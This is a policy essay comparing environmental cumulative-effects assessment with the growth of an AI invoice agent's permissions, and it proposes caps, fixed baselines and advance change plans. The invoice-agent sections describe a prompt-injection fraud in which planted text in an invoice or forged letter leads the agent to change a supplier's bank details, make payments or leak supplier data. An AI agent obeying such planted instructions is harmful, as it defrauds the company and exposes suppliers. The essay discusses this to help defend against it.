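The Council on Environmental Quality's *Considering Cumulative Effects Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (1997), a handbook without legal force, divides an assessment into 11 steps. The Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Policy Framework for Assessing Cumulative Effects under the Impact Assessment Act* (2023) has five steps. The IFC's *Good Practice Handbook on Cumulative Impact Assessment and Management* (2013), which the World Bank's private-sector arm wrote for companies in emerging markets, has six. The American and Canadian steps include mostly the same tasks.

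The assessor first chooses valued components, the parts of the environment or of people's lives that the assessment should protect, such as a trout population, a city's air or a historic neighbourhood. *The Impotence of Cumulative Effects Assessment in Canada* (Duinker and Greig, 2006) traces the term to the early 1980s, when assessors had been spreading their effort so thinly over the whole environment that few parts of it got proper attention. Because the choice depends on what people value, the International Association for Impact Assessment's guide, *Cumulative Effects Assessment*, recommends making it together with the people affected.

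The assessor should then set boundaries based on the component rather than the project. For trout, the assessor would consider the stream and the spawning grounds, even if they cross several counties. In one of the council's examples, a developer proposes a power plant upstream of a spawning ground. The assessor includes an existing mine and planned logging because they affect the spawning ground. Sediment from a nearby farming area enters the water further downstream, so the assessor can leave the farming area out.

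Boundaries in time are harder to set. The assessment should cover the effects for as long as they last, which may be longer than the project. How far back it can go depends on what records exist. Old maps and satellite images of one part of New Mexico show that the total length of roads grew twelvefold between 1935 and 1981, but records of water quality rarely go back that far.

The assessor then lists the other actions that affect the component. Future actions are the hardest to choose. The Council on Environmental Quality warns that counting only funded projects leaves out too many, while counting every proposal ever considered would exaggerate the harm. In Canada, an assessor must include future activities that are certain and should generally include those that are reasonably foreseeable, such as a project for which the developer has publicly announced that it will seek approval.

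The assessor draws a diagram of the pathways from cause to effect. For example, a hydroelectric dam makes the flow of a river rise and fall, which erodes the gravel of the riverbed and sometimes leaves it dry. The trout then have less food and worse places to spawn, so their numbers fall. Anything else that damages the gravel, such as sediment from logging, belongs on the same pathway. A complete diagram would be unmanageable, so the council advises keeping only the important links that the assessor can support with evidence.

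The assessor then compares the total with a threshold, where one exists. A threshold is the level of stress beyond which a component deteriorates badly. Thresholds are clearest for air quality. Under the American rules that the council describes, an assessor who models a new source of pollution must include existing sources up to 50 kilometres away, sources that have a permit but have not started operating, and sources whose applicants are still waiting for a permit. The assessor compares the combined concentration with a national standard based on known harm to health or the environment. Many other components have no established threshold, so the council suggests using policy goals or the component's history. For example, if a river basin has already lost half its wetlands, losing more may seriously weaken its protection against floods.

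Finally, the developer looks for ways to reduce the harm and plans how to monitor the effects. Changing the most damaging pathway reduces the harm most. Someone else often controls that pathway, so the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada advises developers to identify who has the authority to act. In Pennsylvania, highway officials predicted that a new 16-mile road would attract factories, shops and housing that they could not regulate, so they helped pay for a land-use plan that the towns along the route could adopt. Monitoring shows whether the predictions were right, so officials can strengthen or relax the protective measures.

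### How effects combine

Effects are additive when the total equals their sum, as when farms, homes and factories all pump water from the same underground source. They are synergistic when the total is greater. For example, a dam's turbines kill some fish and stun others, which attracts predators that eat more. Effects are antagonistic, or countervailing in the council's terms, when one partly cancels another. Sulphate particles from burning fuel offset some of the warming from greenhouse gases, but they also make the air dirtier, so a gain for one component can be a loss for another.

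Even in simple cases, the combined effect is not always the sum of the separate effects. The Council on Environmental Quality imagines one project that would kill 25 per cent of the trout in a stream and another that would kill 10 per cent. The total is 35 per cent only if they kill different fish. If the second project kills a tenth of the trout that survive the first, the total is 32.5 per cent. If the first project weakens the survivors, the total could be much higher.

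Combined effects differ most from single effects when harm begins only past a threshold. Duinker and Greig describe a hypothetical stream whose fish are unharmed as long as users take no more than 70 per cent of the water. One project would take 40 per cent and another 35 per cent. An assessor who studied either project alone would correctly find no effect on the fish. Together the projects would take 75 per cent, which would devastate the fish.

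Real rivers can end up in a similar position. *Towards Meaningful Cumulative Effects Assessment* (Noble, 2010) cites research showing that authorities had allocated more than 100 per cent of the water in at least one of western Canada's major river systems.

### How good the assessments have been

For years American agencies had a legal duty to assess cumulative effects but no settled method for doing so. According to the IAIA, this was often a central issue in lawsuits and led the American and Canadian governments to publish guidance in the late 1990s.

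The 1997 American handbook reports a review of 89 of the short environmental assessments, all from the first half of 1992. Only 35 mentioned cumulative effects. Of those, 18 analyzed them, and eight concluded that there were none but gave no evidence. The sample is old and leaves out full impact statements. But agencies were then preparing about 45,000 short assessments a year and only 450 full statements, so nearly all their reviews were of the short kind.

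In 1995, Canada began requiring federal environmental assessments to cover cumulative effects. Baxter, Ross and Spaling reviewed 12 Canadian assessments in 2001. According to Duinker and Greig, the review found that assessors had treated cumulative effects too much like the effects of a single project, chosen the scope poorly, and done weak analysis and follow-up. Duinker and Greig argued that the usual practice was doing more harm than good, because people could wrongly believe that someone was looking after the environment. They based this argument on about two decades of experience rather than a formal review, and they gave few examples of bad assessments.

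Practice does not seem to have improved much over the following decade. Sinclair, Doelle and Duinker (2016), in *Looking Up, Down, and Sideways*, wrote that understanding remained weak and progress slow after 25 years of effort, and that some people treated the work as a legal formality. Canadian assessors have applied numerical thresholds to fewer than one in ten valued components, and often called an effect insignificant even when it exceeded the threshold.

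These verdicts are less independent than they look. Duinker helped to write two of them, and he, Greig and Noble all co-wrote the IAIA guide. The reviews of 89 American and 12 Canadian assessments carry more weight because they examined actual cases, and they reach similar conclusions. But they examined documents, so they don't show whether rivers fared worse where the analysis was poor.

### Why each project looks negligible

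The IAIA tells assessors to consider a project's effects "in addition to" those of other actions and not "compared to" them, because a project's share of the total shrinks as the effects of other actions grow. Suppose a new mill would discharge 2 tonnes of a pollutant a year. In a river that already receives 10 tonnes, the mill would account for a sixth of the new total. In a river that already receives 98 tonnes, it would account for only 2 per cent. An assessor might call that negligible, even though the extra 2 tonnes may be enough to kill the fish.

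A developer who wants approval for one project has little reason to study other developers' projects, and may not be able to. Duinker and Greig know of assessors who could not obtain other developers' plans. The usual result is an ordinary project assessment with a token chapter on cumulative effects at the end.

Assessors can also miss a joint effect because of the order in which they work. If they first look for a project's own effects and study cumulative effects only where they find some, they will approve both withdrawals from the hypothetical stream. Canada's guidance reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. It calls for assessing cumulative effects on any component for which the developer predicts even slight harm after protective measures, but neither withdrawal would harm the fish on its own. Assessors would consider cumulative effects on the fish only for another reason, such as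 public concern.

Judging every project by the total creates the opposite problem. Once a river is badly polluted, even a trivial discharge adds to a serious total, so every project would need the longest kind of study. An agency could avoid this by considering only whether a project would noticeably change the existing total, but then each small share would look negligible again.

The usual response is to assess the whole region instead of each project. A government studies an entire river basin, estimates how much stress each component can bear and compares several possible futures, ideally before developers apply. This avoids the problem of each project's share looking negligible, because the assessor starts with the total. Duinker and Greig propose exempting small projects from most of the work, having large ones check their effects against the regional study, and charging developers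 who use it. Noble also argues for a regional approach, in which regional studies and decisions on single projects inform each other.

Unlike a project assessment, a regional assessment may have no definite proposal to consider unless the government is preparing a land-use plan. Someone must also act on its findings, but Duinker and Greig mention a framework for the Oak Ridges Moraine, an ecologically sensitive area in southern Ontario, that was never put into effect. A study only informs decisions, unlike the legally binding limits at issue after *Yahey v. British Columbia* (2021).

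A more modest approach is to require a short cumulative analysis for projects too minor for a full assessment. The Government of British Columbia's *Cumulative Effects Analysis Guidance for Qualified Environmental Professionals* covers such projects. A company could similarly let a manager make a minor change to an agent without a full review, provided the manager first checks the change against everything the agent can already do.

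### The invoice agent's valued components

For the invoice agent, a reviewer could choose four components: the money it can pay out without approval, the data exposed, the actions that nobody can undo, and the hours it runs without human checks. Strictly speaking, the hours are a source of risk rather than something to protect, but they affect the other three.

The boundary should follow the money and the data rather than the agent. It would include the mailbox, the supplier records, the payment system and outgoing email, along with anyone or anything else that can change them. Suppose the purchasing department had its own agent that updated supplier records from emails. The fraud would then have worked even if the invoice agent had stopped at step 2, because one agent would have changed the account and the other would have paid into it. No segmentation test would treat the two agents as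 one project, so they are the closest parallel to unrelated factories on the same river.

The assessment would cover the period from the original review through any changes the company already plans. It should include permissions that the agent holds but has never used, just as the air-quality rules include factories that have a permit but haven't opened.

The table assumes an eight-hour working day and at most five payments an hour. Hours count as unchecked when nobody is at work to notice a problem. The sums are upper limits on losses rather than predictions, since nearly all the payments would be legitimate.

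| Step | Money that can leave unapproved in a day | Data exposed | Actions nobody can undo | Unchecked hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As reviewed | €0 | Invoices and other mail in the mailbox | None, since it only writes drafts | 0 |
| 1. Read supplier records | €0 | Suppliers' bank and contact details as well | None | 0 |
| 2. Pay up to €500 unapproved | €20,000 | No change | Small payments | 0 |
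| 3. Raise the limit to €2,000 | €80,000 | No change | Larger payments | 0 |
| 4. Email suppliers | €80,000 | The same data, which the agent can now send out | Emails as well | 0 |
| 5. Edit supplier records | €80,000, now to any account | No change | Payments to accounts nobody has checked | 0 |
| 6. Use a stronger model | Same ceiling, but the chance of misuse is untested | Untested | Untested | 0 |
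| 7. Run overnight with helper agents | €240,000, or more if helpers also pay | Possibly open to helpers too | More of them before anyone notices | 16 |

The zeros in the last column are generous, because a clerk who no longer approves small payments may not be watching them either.

The effects of steps 3 and 7 multiply. Raising the limit quadruples the daily ceiling and running all night triples it, so together they raise it from €20,000 to €240,000. A manager who assessed each change separately against the original €20,000 would add €60,000 for the higher limit and €40,000 for the longer hours, and expect a ceiling of €120,000, half the true figure.

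Step 5 doesn't change the sum, so a reviewer who tracked only the amount of money would see €80,000 before and after, and might agree that the change was minor. The risk appears only when the reviewer tracks the part that can go to an account no person has checked. With step 2 alone, that amount is zero, because the agent pays only the accounts on file. With step 5 alone, it is also zero, as long as the clerk checks the account before approving each payment. With both, it is up to €20,000 a day, and step 3 has already raised this to €80,000. The combined effect is therefore greater than the two separate effects added together.

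The fraud requires the agent to read mail from outsiders, change the account and make the payment. The agent could read that mail from the start, but it could make payments only after step 2 and change accounts only after step 5. A table that lists only changes would leave out the agent's access to mail, so the reviewer also needs a row for what the agent could do at the first review.

The table also shows a risk unrelated to payments, created by two steps that each seemed harmless when the manager approved them. Step 1 let the agent read every supplier's bank details, but it had no way to send them anywhere until step 4 let it send emails. An instruction planted in an invoice could now make it send one supplier's details to another, or to a stranger pretending to be a supplier.

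Step 4 could also have an antagonistic effect. If the agent had to email a supplier's existing address and wait for confirmation before changing the supplier's bank details, its ability to send emails would make the fraud harder. Whether the step increases or reduces the risk depends on how the company sets it up.

Once the reviewer has traced the pathway, the company can block it at the point where that takes the least effort. It could require a person to confirm every change of bank details, which would take the clerk far less time than going back to approving every payment. To monitor the result, it could regularly compare the accounts that received money with the bank details a person last checked.

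Cumulative effects are in some respects easier to assess for software than for rivers. The company can run a copy of the agent with invented suppliers, send it forged letters and remove one permission at a time, whereas ecologists can't test a dam on a copy of a river. If the company's systems log every change in access, the reviewer can also reconstruct the agent's history, which is rarely possible for a river.

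### Missing units, thresholds and recovery

Euros, exposed records and unchecked hours have no common unit, so the reviewer can't combine them into one total for the agent, as an assessor can with sulphur dioxide from a power station and a ship that mixes in the same air. Scoring each component from one to five would produce a total, but the Council on Environmental Quality warns that changing the assumptions behind such indices can dramatically change the result. It is usually better to judge each component separately.

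Percentages can mislead even within a single component. In a hypothetical example from the council's handbook, development has already destroyed 78 per cent of an area's original wetlands. Later projects destroy 1 per cent of the remaining wetlands each year for five years, another 0.5 per cent once, and 1.5 per cent a year for ten years. By those figures, the total loss would be about 82 per cent of the original wetlands, but the handbook gives 95 per cent. The example shows how easily a total goes wrong when the parts have different baselines. A company that recorded each rise in an agent's payment limit as a percentage of the previous limit could make the same mistake.

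There is no tested threshold for an agent's cumulative effects. Nobody has shown that a company can safely let an agent pay out €20,000 a day without approval but not €80,000, or that 16 unchecked hours are too many. Ecologists often lack good thresholds too, but for some of the components they assess, they can study how a population responded to past stress. Even without that evidence, the company can forbid outcomes it refuses to accept, such as any payment to an account that no person has checked.

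Ecosystems also recover, at least partly, from a disturbance. Environmental effects accumulate when a second disturbance arrives before the ecosystem has recovered from the first, so spacing projects out can reduce the damage. An agent's permissions don't weaken over time, so leaving more time between steps 2 and 5 would not have made the combination any safer.

The most important difference from pollution is that people look for ways to exploit an agent. An assessor can reasonably estimate how often two pollutants in a river will meet in a harmful concentration, but a fraudster who learns that an agent can both change accounts and send payments will deliberately combine them. A reviewer should therefore give little weight to how rarely the agent uses both in ordinary work.

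## Fixed baselines and limits on the running total

Under a limit on the running total, a reviewer measures how much a chosen quantity has grown since a fixed starting point, regardless of who caused the growth or how many steps it took. The reviewer therefore doesn't need to decide which steps belong together. For the invoice agent, such a limit could have forced a review in month 4, before the agent could edit bank details, but only if the company had chosen a suitable quantity to measure.

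Suppose a company reviews only changes that increase some quantity by more than 20 per cent, and a team makes ten increases of 15 per cent each. If the team compares each version with the one before, no change triggers a review, yet the quantity grows about fourfold (1.15¹⁰ ≈ 4.05). If it compares each version with the last one reviewed, the second change triggers a review because the total increase is then about 32 per cent (1.15² ≈ 1.32). Anthropic's former trigger for accumulated change used the second comparison.

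Even then, reviewers in this example would see a 32 per cent rise five times and might accept it each time, and the quantity would end at four times its original size. If the company had instead capped the quantity at double its level in the original version, the fifth change would have exceeded the cap, because 1.15⁵ is about 2.01.

Baselines can also move because people forget. In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly used the term "shifting baselines" to describe how each generation measures decline from the conditions it first encountered and ignores what earlier generations lost. This can happen sooner in a workplace, because staff change jobs much faster than generations pass. A manager who took over the invoice agent in month 7 would find that it already paid suppliers and edited their bank details, and might regard permission to run overnight as its first real expansion.

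### An allowance for dirtier air

The US Clean Air Act both caps the total and tests single changes, so it shows what each can do. Where the air is cleaner than national standards require, the Act's "prevention of significant deterioration" programme limits how much dirtier it may become. The federal rule, *Prevention of significant deterioration of air quality* (eCFR), sets a maximum rise above a baseline for each pollutant. Lawyers call this maximum an increment, though it limits the total rise, not a single change. The table shows the limits on the rise in the yearly average, in micrograms per cubic metre, as of July 2026.

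| Pollutant | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine particles (PM2.5) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Coarser particles (PM10) | 4 | 17 | 34 |
| Sulphur dioxide | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Nitrogen dioxide | 2.5 | 25 | 50 |

Class I includes the larger national parks and wilderness areas. Most other places start in Class II, and a state can ask to move some of them to Class III. Particles and sulphur dioxide also have limits over shorter periods, which a location may exceed once a year. The national standards also apply, so an area may have to stop adding pollution before it has used its whole allowance.

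In a Class II area with a baseline of 15 micrograms of nitrogen dioxide, the average may rise to 40. If a new factory adds 12 and several small workshops add 8 between them, 5 remain. The next large factory must show that its emissions, combined with all the other increases, would stay within the limit. If it would add 6, it has to pollute less or go elsewhere.

The workshops count even though they are too small to need this kind of permit. They begin to use up the allowance on the day the area's first large polluter submits a complete permit application after the programme's start date for that pollutant. Growth in small sources before that day becomes part of the baseline. Stensvaag (2011), in *Preventing Significant Deterioration Under the Clean Air Act*, criticises the way these dates arise as random and chaotic. If no large factory applies for twenty years, small ones can keep raising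 the level from which officials will later measure deterioration. A company could avoid this by fixing an agent's baseline at its first review instead of waiting for someone to request a large change.

The allowance has another weakness. Small sources use it up, but the federal permit rule puts the burden of proof on the next large applicant. The allowance goes to whichever sources come first, even if a later project would be more useful.

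### Counting one plant's projects

A large existing plant needs a new permit only for a "major modification". The owner first calculates whether the project would raise emissions by a significant amount, which is 40 tons a year for nitrogen oxides or sulphur dioxide, 10 for fine particles and 0.6 for lead. If it would, the owner adds the plant's other increases and subtracts its other decreases, going back to five years before construction begins. The project is a major modification only if this net total is also significant.

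The owner does the five-year count only when a single change is large enough, so the count misses a series of small ones. Four separate changes of 30 tons each would add 120 tons of nitrogen oxides, but none would trigger the count because each is below 40 tons.

Regulators therefore still have to decide which changes form one project. In its notice *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Nonattainment New Source Review (NNSR)* (2018), the federal Environmental Protection Agency says owners should combine changes that are "substantially related", technically or economically. The agency presumes that changes three or more years apart are unrelated, unless the facts show otherwise. It reasons that such changes probably belong to different planning and funding cycles, and that a long gap makes it less likely that an owner deliberately split one project. It had proposed a binding definition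 in 2006 but found it too difficult to draw a clear line.

An EPA fact sheet (2018) adds that changes don't belong together just because they support the plant's overall purpose. A shared purpose of "automating accounts payable" would therefore not be enough to link the invoice agent's changes, just as "modernising the code" was not enough in California. The changes took only nine months, so the three-year presumption would not separate them, but steps 2 and 5 would still count as unrelated under the EPA test, as they do under the independent utility test.

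A plant can offset the emissions from a new boiler by closing an old one, which lawyers call netting. The decrease counts in the five-year total only if it is enforceable and matters about as much to public health as the increase. A company that let managers trade an agent's permissions would need a similar condition. Otherwise a manager could give up the agent's access to an unused calendar in return for access to bank details.

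Since 2020 the EPA has let owners subtract decreases within a project in the first calculation too. The D.C. Circuit upheld this rule in July 2026, in *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency*, but gave an example of how an owner might abuse it. Suppose a plant makes one change that adds 30 tons, another that adds 60 and a third that removes 25. If the owner can treat the second and third as one project, that project adds 35 tons. It and the first change are each below the 40-ton threshold, so the plant avoids the permit although its emissions have risen by 65 tons. An owner can therefore escape review by grouping changes as well as by splitting them. The court thought enforcement could deal with false groupings.

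The same case involved a promise to cut emissions later. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, has been building two gas turbines at a coal plant without this permit because it expects to retire older units. Until it retires them, the old units and the new turbines can run at the same time. The court did not decide whether some delays would be too long. Similarly, if a manager obtained a new permission for an agent by promising to withdraw another one next year, the agent would hold both until then.

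The EPA has recently moved away from stricter counting. In 2024 it proposed to define a project more precisely and to require better records from owners who subtract decreases. It withdrew that proposal for lack of justification in a 2025 notice with the same title as the 2018 one. In May 2026 it proposed to let developers build the non-emitting parts of a site before they have a permit. Sidley's *EPA Proposal Could Reduce New Source Review-Related Delays for Major Construction Projects* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes this proposal as leaving the substantive requirements for polluting equipment unchanged. Bracewell (2026), another law firm, reports a July proposal on public participation in permits for smaller sources. Neither proposal is about the size of the allowances.

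### A limit on the whole plant

An owner can avoid most of these arguments by accepting a plantwide applicability limit, a cap on the plant's total yearly emissions of one pollutant. As long as the plant complies, the usual test for a major modification does not apply to that pollutant. If the cap is 500 tons and the plant emits 460, the owner can add a boiler that emits 90 tons and cut 60 elsewhere. The new total of 490 is under the cap, so no official has to decide whether the two changes are one project.

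Officials calculate the starting figure from past emissions, and the rule lets an owner choose any 24 consecutive months from the previous ten years, or from the previous five for a power station. A plant that emitted 300 tons a year at its busiest and emits 200 now can start from 300. The longer period is meant to allow for a bad year, but it also rewards an owner for having polluted more in the past. If a company introduced a cap for the invoice agent in month 9 and started from what the agent could do by then, it would reward the manager in the same way.

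A cap on the total also counts growth that doesn't look like a change. Under the test for single projects, longer operating hours generally don't count as a modification unless a permit forbids them, but the extra emissions still count against the surrounding area's allowance. Running the agent overnight, the first half of step 7, is the same kind of growth. A cap can also count the autonomy an agent gains when its clerk stops reading the drafts, but only if the company measures how many payments a person has checked.

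### Many permits and one treaty

A government can also exceed a limit that nobody has expressed as a number. In *Yahey v. British Columbia* (2021), the Supreme Court of British Columbia ruled on a claim by the Blueberry River First Nations, an Indigenous community in the north-east of the province whose ancestors joined Treaty 8 in 1900. The treaty protected their hunting, fishing and trapping but allowed the government to "take up" land for purposes such as mining and logging. Over several decades, the province authorised gas wells, pipelines, roads, logging and dams across their territory of about 38,000 square kilometres. Earlier treaty claims had challenged single permits or particular regulations, but Blueberry argued that all the permits together had broken the treaty.

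By 2016, 73 per cent of the territory lay within 250 metres of an industrial disturbance and 84 per cent within 500 metres. A dataset from 2018 put the figures at 85 and 91 per cent, but it also counted features such as trails and communities, so the increase does not measure two years of development. The province objected that these figures exaggerated the harm, since people can still hunt in a clear-cut. That criticism is fair, but Justice Burke did not rely on the figures alone. She also accepted evidence that moose and caribou had declined, and heard from Blueberry members about what had happened to their hunting and trapping grounds.

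Environment Canada's management threshold for caribou was a maximum of 35 per cent of a herd's range disturbed by people and natural events, which would give the herd a 60 per cent chance of sustaining itself. Government reports from 2009 and 2010 suggested that 79 to 93 per cent of one herd's range within the territory was already disturbed. Officials had therefore known for about a decade that the total was far above the threshold, but kept approving projects one at a time.

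Burke ruled that the province had breached the treaty by allowing this development without assessing its cumulative effects or making sure that Blueberry could still exercise their rights. She declared that the province could no longer authorise activities that broke the treaty's promises. She also ordered both sides to negotiate enforceable ways to manage the cumulative effects, and suspended the ban for six months to give them time. Hamilton and Ettinger (2021) read the order as a halt to all further industrial permits if the talks failed. The order's wording is narrower, but the province would have struggled to justify many new projects because Burke had found that too little suitable land was left.

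The province did not appeal, according to vLex's entry on the case. In a January 2023 agreement, it limited new oil and gas disturbance in the territory to 750 hectares a year. A yearly limit is simple to check, but the disturbed area could still grow by 7,500 hectares in ten years unless land recovers or someone restores it. *Regulation and Litigation of Cumulative Effects Post-Yahey* reports that other Indigenous groups have filed almost identical claims elsewhere in Canada, and that it was too early to know how well Blueberry's settlement would work.

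The court could find a breach without deciding whether a road and a gas well were parts of the same project. But by then most of the damage had occurred, and Blueberry did not ask the court to cancel existing permits. A limit that a company sets in advance can stop the step that would exceed it.

### Changes to insurers' and banks' models

Financial regulators apply similar ideas to mathematical models. In the European Union, an insurer can use its own model to calculate how much capital it must hold against losses, once its supervisor has approved the model. The supervisor must also approve major changes to the model and the insurer's policy on model changes. That policy has to specify when a combination of minor changes counts as a major one.

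Under a different rule, EU banks with approved credit risk models may not split one material change into several that would each fall into a less serious category. Someone must still decide what the single change was, and the rule would probably not have caught the invoice agent's manager, who had no single plan to split.

The insurers' approach fits the invoice agent better, because it requires the company to say in advance how minor changes add up, whatever the reason for each. An insurer can also conveniently measure every change in one unit, its effect on the capital the insurer must hold. Even so, if one change raised the requirement by 4 per cent and another lowered it by 4 per cent, they would cancel out in a simple sum, although the model had changed twice. The company with the invoice agent could copy two parts of this rule by writing down its method for adding up minor changes and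 having someone other than the manager approve that method.

### What a company could cap

A percentage limit would not work for the invoice agent's payments. At the first review, the agent could not pay out anything without approval, and any percentage of zero is zero. The cap would have to be an absolute amount, as it is for air pollution. The table shows four caps, using invented figures and the earlier assumption of at most five payments an hour.

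| Quantity | Cap | First step that breaks it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money that can leave unapproved in a day | €25,000 | Step 3, which raises the ceiling from €20,000 to €80,000 | Ignores who receives the money |
| Unapproved money that can go to an account no person has checked | €0 | Step 5 | Someone must think of it first |
| Hours a day with nobody at work to notice a problem | 2 | Step 7 | Measures presence, not attention |
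| Tools added since the first review | 3 | Step 7 | Treats reading a record and editing it as equal |

The first cap would bring reviewers in at month 4. They would know that the agent could read mail from outsiders and send money, and they could attach a condition about who may change accounts, even before seeing a proposal to edit bank details. The manager might avoid that review by raising the limit on each payment to €2,000 while having the payment system stop at €25,000 a day. Step 5 would then pass without breaking the cap. The fraud would still be possible, but a stranger could take at most €25,000 a day, even with the agent running overnight.

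That could still amount to €750,000 in 30 days. The air rules have separate limits for hours, days and years because a level that is tolerable for a day may be harmful for a year. Similarly, the company would need a monthly cap as well as a daily one.

The second cap works whichever permission is granted first, because granting the other would violate it. No one would have to decide whether the two changes were related or remember why a manager approved the earlier one.

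Counting tools is the easiest method but the least useful, because the agent would gain the dangerous tool without exceeding the cap, and the company would review it only at the last step. A cap on skill would be even harder to justify, because the company wants a model that makes fewer mistakes. For step 6, repeating the original tests makes more sense than limiting how good the model can be.

The company should also apply the money caps to the payment system as a whole rather than to each agent, so that they cover the purchasing department's agent too, just as an area's factories and workshops share one allowance. A shared cap would raise the problem of how to divide it among departments, since the first to deploy an agent could use most of it.

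### Arbitrary numbers and room to fill

Without a tested threshold for agents, any figure is partly arbitrary, and a manager who needs an extra €1,000 in a busy week will find the limit senseless. Most limits in environmental law are partly arbitrary too. Environment Canada based its caribou threshold on research into how herds respond to disturbance, but someone still had to decide that a 60 per cent chance of survival was good enough.

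The complaint is a good reason to choose the cap carefully and allow recorded exceptions, but it doesn't justify having no cap, because the manager would then go on deciding case by case what counts as minor. The company can set the cap before anyone wants a particular change and base it on something it knows, such as how large a loss it could absorb or how much its insurance would cover.

A cap also tends to become a target. The air programme lets clean air get dirtier up to the allowance, and a factory owner may feel entitled to use whatever is left. A manager could similarly argue that an agent's new permission needs no justification because the total is still under the limit. The company can reduce this effect by still asking for a business reason for each permission and starting a review at, say, 70 per cent of the cap. A cap of zero avoids the problem, but a company can set one for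 only a few outcomes before the agent stops being worth having.

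## Approving a range of future changes in advance

A cap limits how far an agent's powers can grow, but someone still has to judge each change that stays under it. Reviewers can make many of those judgements at the first review by listing the changes a team may make later, the test each one must pass and when the approval ends. Any other change needs a new review. For the invoice agent, this would reverse the company's policy of letting a change go ahead unless the manager calls it major. Versions of the idea exist in American environmental law, medical device rules and several 2026 proposals for AI agents. Its main weakness is that a team has an incentive to ask for a long list.

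### Reviewing a programme before its projects

A programme review assesses a planned series of actions as a whole before anyone takes the first. The leading American case is the D.C. Circuit's *Scientists' Institute for Public Information, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1973), about "breeder" reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they use. The Atomic Energy Commission was spending over $100 million a year on developing them. It predicted that by 2000 they would have as much generating capacity as all existing American power stations, and would have produced 600,000 cubic feet of highly radioactive waste. The Commission accepted that it had to prepare an environmental impact statement for each major test facility and demonstration plant, but not that it had to prepare one for the whole programme, at least not yet.

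The court ordered a statement on the programme because money spent on developing a technology creates pressure to use it. Once the Commission knew exactly what commercial breeders would do to the environment, it would already have spent the money that could have gone to alternatives. But a statement written too early would contain only guesswork. The law required "predictions, but not prophecy", Judge Wright wrote, and he set out four questions for deciding when to prepare one:

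- How likely is the technology to become commercially feasible, and how soon?
- How much useful information is there about its effects and about the alternatives?
- How far is the programme committing resources and closing off options?
- How severe would the effects be?

All four pointed to an immediate review. The Commission had objected that a review would require a crystal ball, yet it had already published a cost-benefit analysis with projections beyond 2000. The court thought environmental forecasts could be as accurate as the economic ones. It added that an agency deciding to wait should give its reasons and reconsider regularly, perhaps every year.

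The economic forecasts proved far too optimistic. In 1969 the Commission estimated that utilities would build 49 breeders in the 1980s and 453 in the 1990s. By 1975, according to figures cited in *Appropriate Scope of an Environmental Impact Statement*, the 1976 Duke note, nobody expected a commercial breeder before 1990 or a competitive one before 2010. This shows how quickly a programme review can go out of date. It doesn't make the ruling wrong, because the court expected the Commission to amend its statement as the programme progressed.

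The Environmental Law Reporter's *Application of NEPA to Long-Range Technology Development Programs* (1973) calls the result a "tiered" approach. A broad statement covers questions common to the whole programme, such as how much waste the country would have to store and whether other energy sources would be better. A later statement on one plant covers questions specific to its site. Officials don't have to reopen the general questions for every plant, but they also can't skip them because a plant is small.

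A later review can rely on the broad one only while the broad one remains accurate. The 1978 regulations, since repealed, required agencies to supplement an impact statement after substantial changes to the proposal or significant new information. In June 2023, Congress added a time limit. An agency can rely on a programme document for five years without reviewing its analysis again, unless there are substantial new circumstances or information about how serious the harm is. After that, it must re-evaluate the analysis and its assumptions. Five years would be far too long for the invoice agent, which changed seven times in nine months.

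The larger difficulty is that someone must propose a programme before it can be reviewed. In *Kleppe* (1976), the Supreme Court required no regional statement on coal because nobody had proposed a regional plan. A shared goal may not be enough. The Duke note describes a case in which the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered a study of a 280-mile road corridor before officials could build a 27-mile section, partly because of evidence that three states saw a continuous highway as a long-range goal. After the Supreme Court sent the case back, the Second Circuit reversed itself because the short section was useful on its own.

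The invoice agent's manager had a backlog but no programme. But a company, unlike a court, can require a plan before giving the first approval, and Judge Wright's questions help to decide what the plan should cover. If the company expected to save the clerk's time, it was likely from the start that the agent would come to make payments without a clerk's approval. The finance staff already knew how fraud with bank details works. Restoring the clerk's approval would be awkward once the clerk had moved to other duties, and money paid to a fraudster may be impossible to recover. On all four counts, the first reviewers should have considered unapproved payments before the agent could make any.

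### How the FDA counts software changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with constant small updates to the software in medical devices. Before selling many kinds of device, a manufacturer must send the FDA a submission called a 510(k) to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. If the FDA agrees, it "clears" the device. The manufacturer then needs a new clearance for any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or for a major change in what the device is for.

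The manufacturer is the first to judge whether a change is significant, so it could find every update insignificant. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), which is non-binding guidance, addresses this by using the version the FDA most recently cleared as the baseline for each change. If the cumulative effect of all changes since that version crosses the threshold, the manufacturer should submit a new 510(k). Anthropic's former trigger for accumulated change used the same kind of baseline.

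A manufacturer that decides against a new submission must document the change, and FDA investigators can ask to see its records. When it does submit one, it should also describe any earlier changes that didn't need a submission but concern details covered in the first 510(k). Each clearance sets a new baseline, so a device can still change a lot over ten years. But FDA staff see the device at every stage, while only the manager saw the invoice agent's changes.

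Several other parts of the guidance would suit an agent. Manufacturers can't exempt an update by calling it an improvement, because improvements count as significant changes just as deteriorations do. Passing routine tests doesn't remove the need for a new submission if the manufacturer's own risk assessment found that the change could significantly affect safety. The FDA notes that software tends to fail systematically rather than at random, which makes the probability of a failure hard to estimate. Where manufacturers can't estimate the overall probability of harm, they should judge the risk by its severity alone. The same advice makes sense for the risk of a forged letter about bank details.

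One question in the FDA's flowchart is whether a change creates or alters a safeguard against significant harm. Answering it would have stopped the invoice agent's manager at steps 2 and 5, because each removed such a safeguard. Step 2 removed the clerk's approval for small payments, and step 5 removed the fixed bank account. The manager had called step 5 minor by comparing it with the previous month's version rather than the version the company had reviewed.

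### A change plan approved with the device

Comparison with a baseline catches accumulated change only after some of it has happened. The FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), a draft guidance document, explains that in December 2022 Congress created a way to approve changes to medical devices in advance. A manufacturer can submit a change control plan with its device, and the FDA reviews both. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission for each one. This resembles the EU AI Act's exemption for changes that a provider planned and assessed from the start, except that under the American scheme a government agency always examines the plan.

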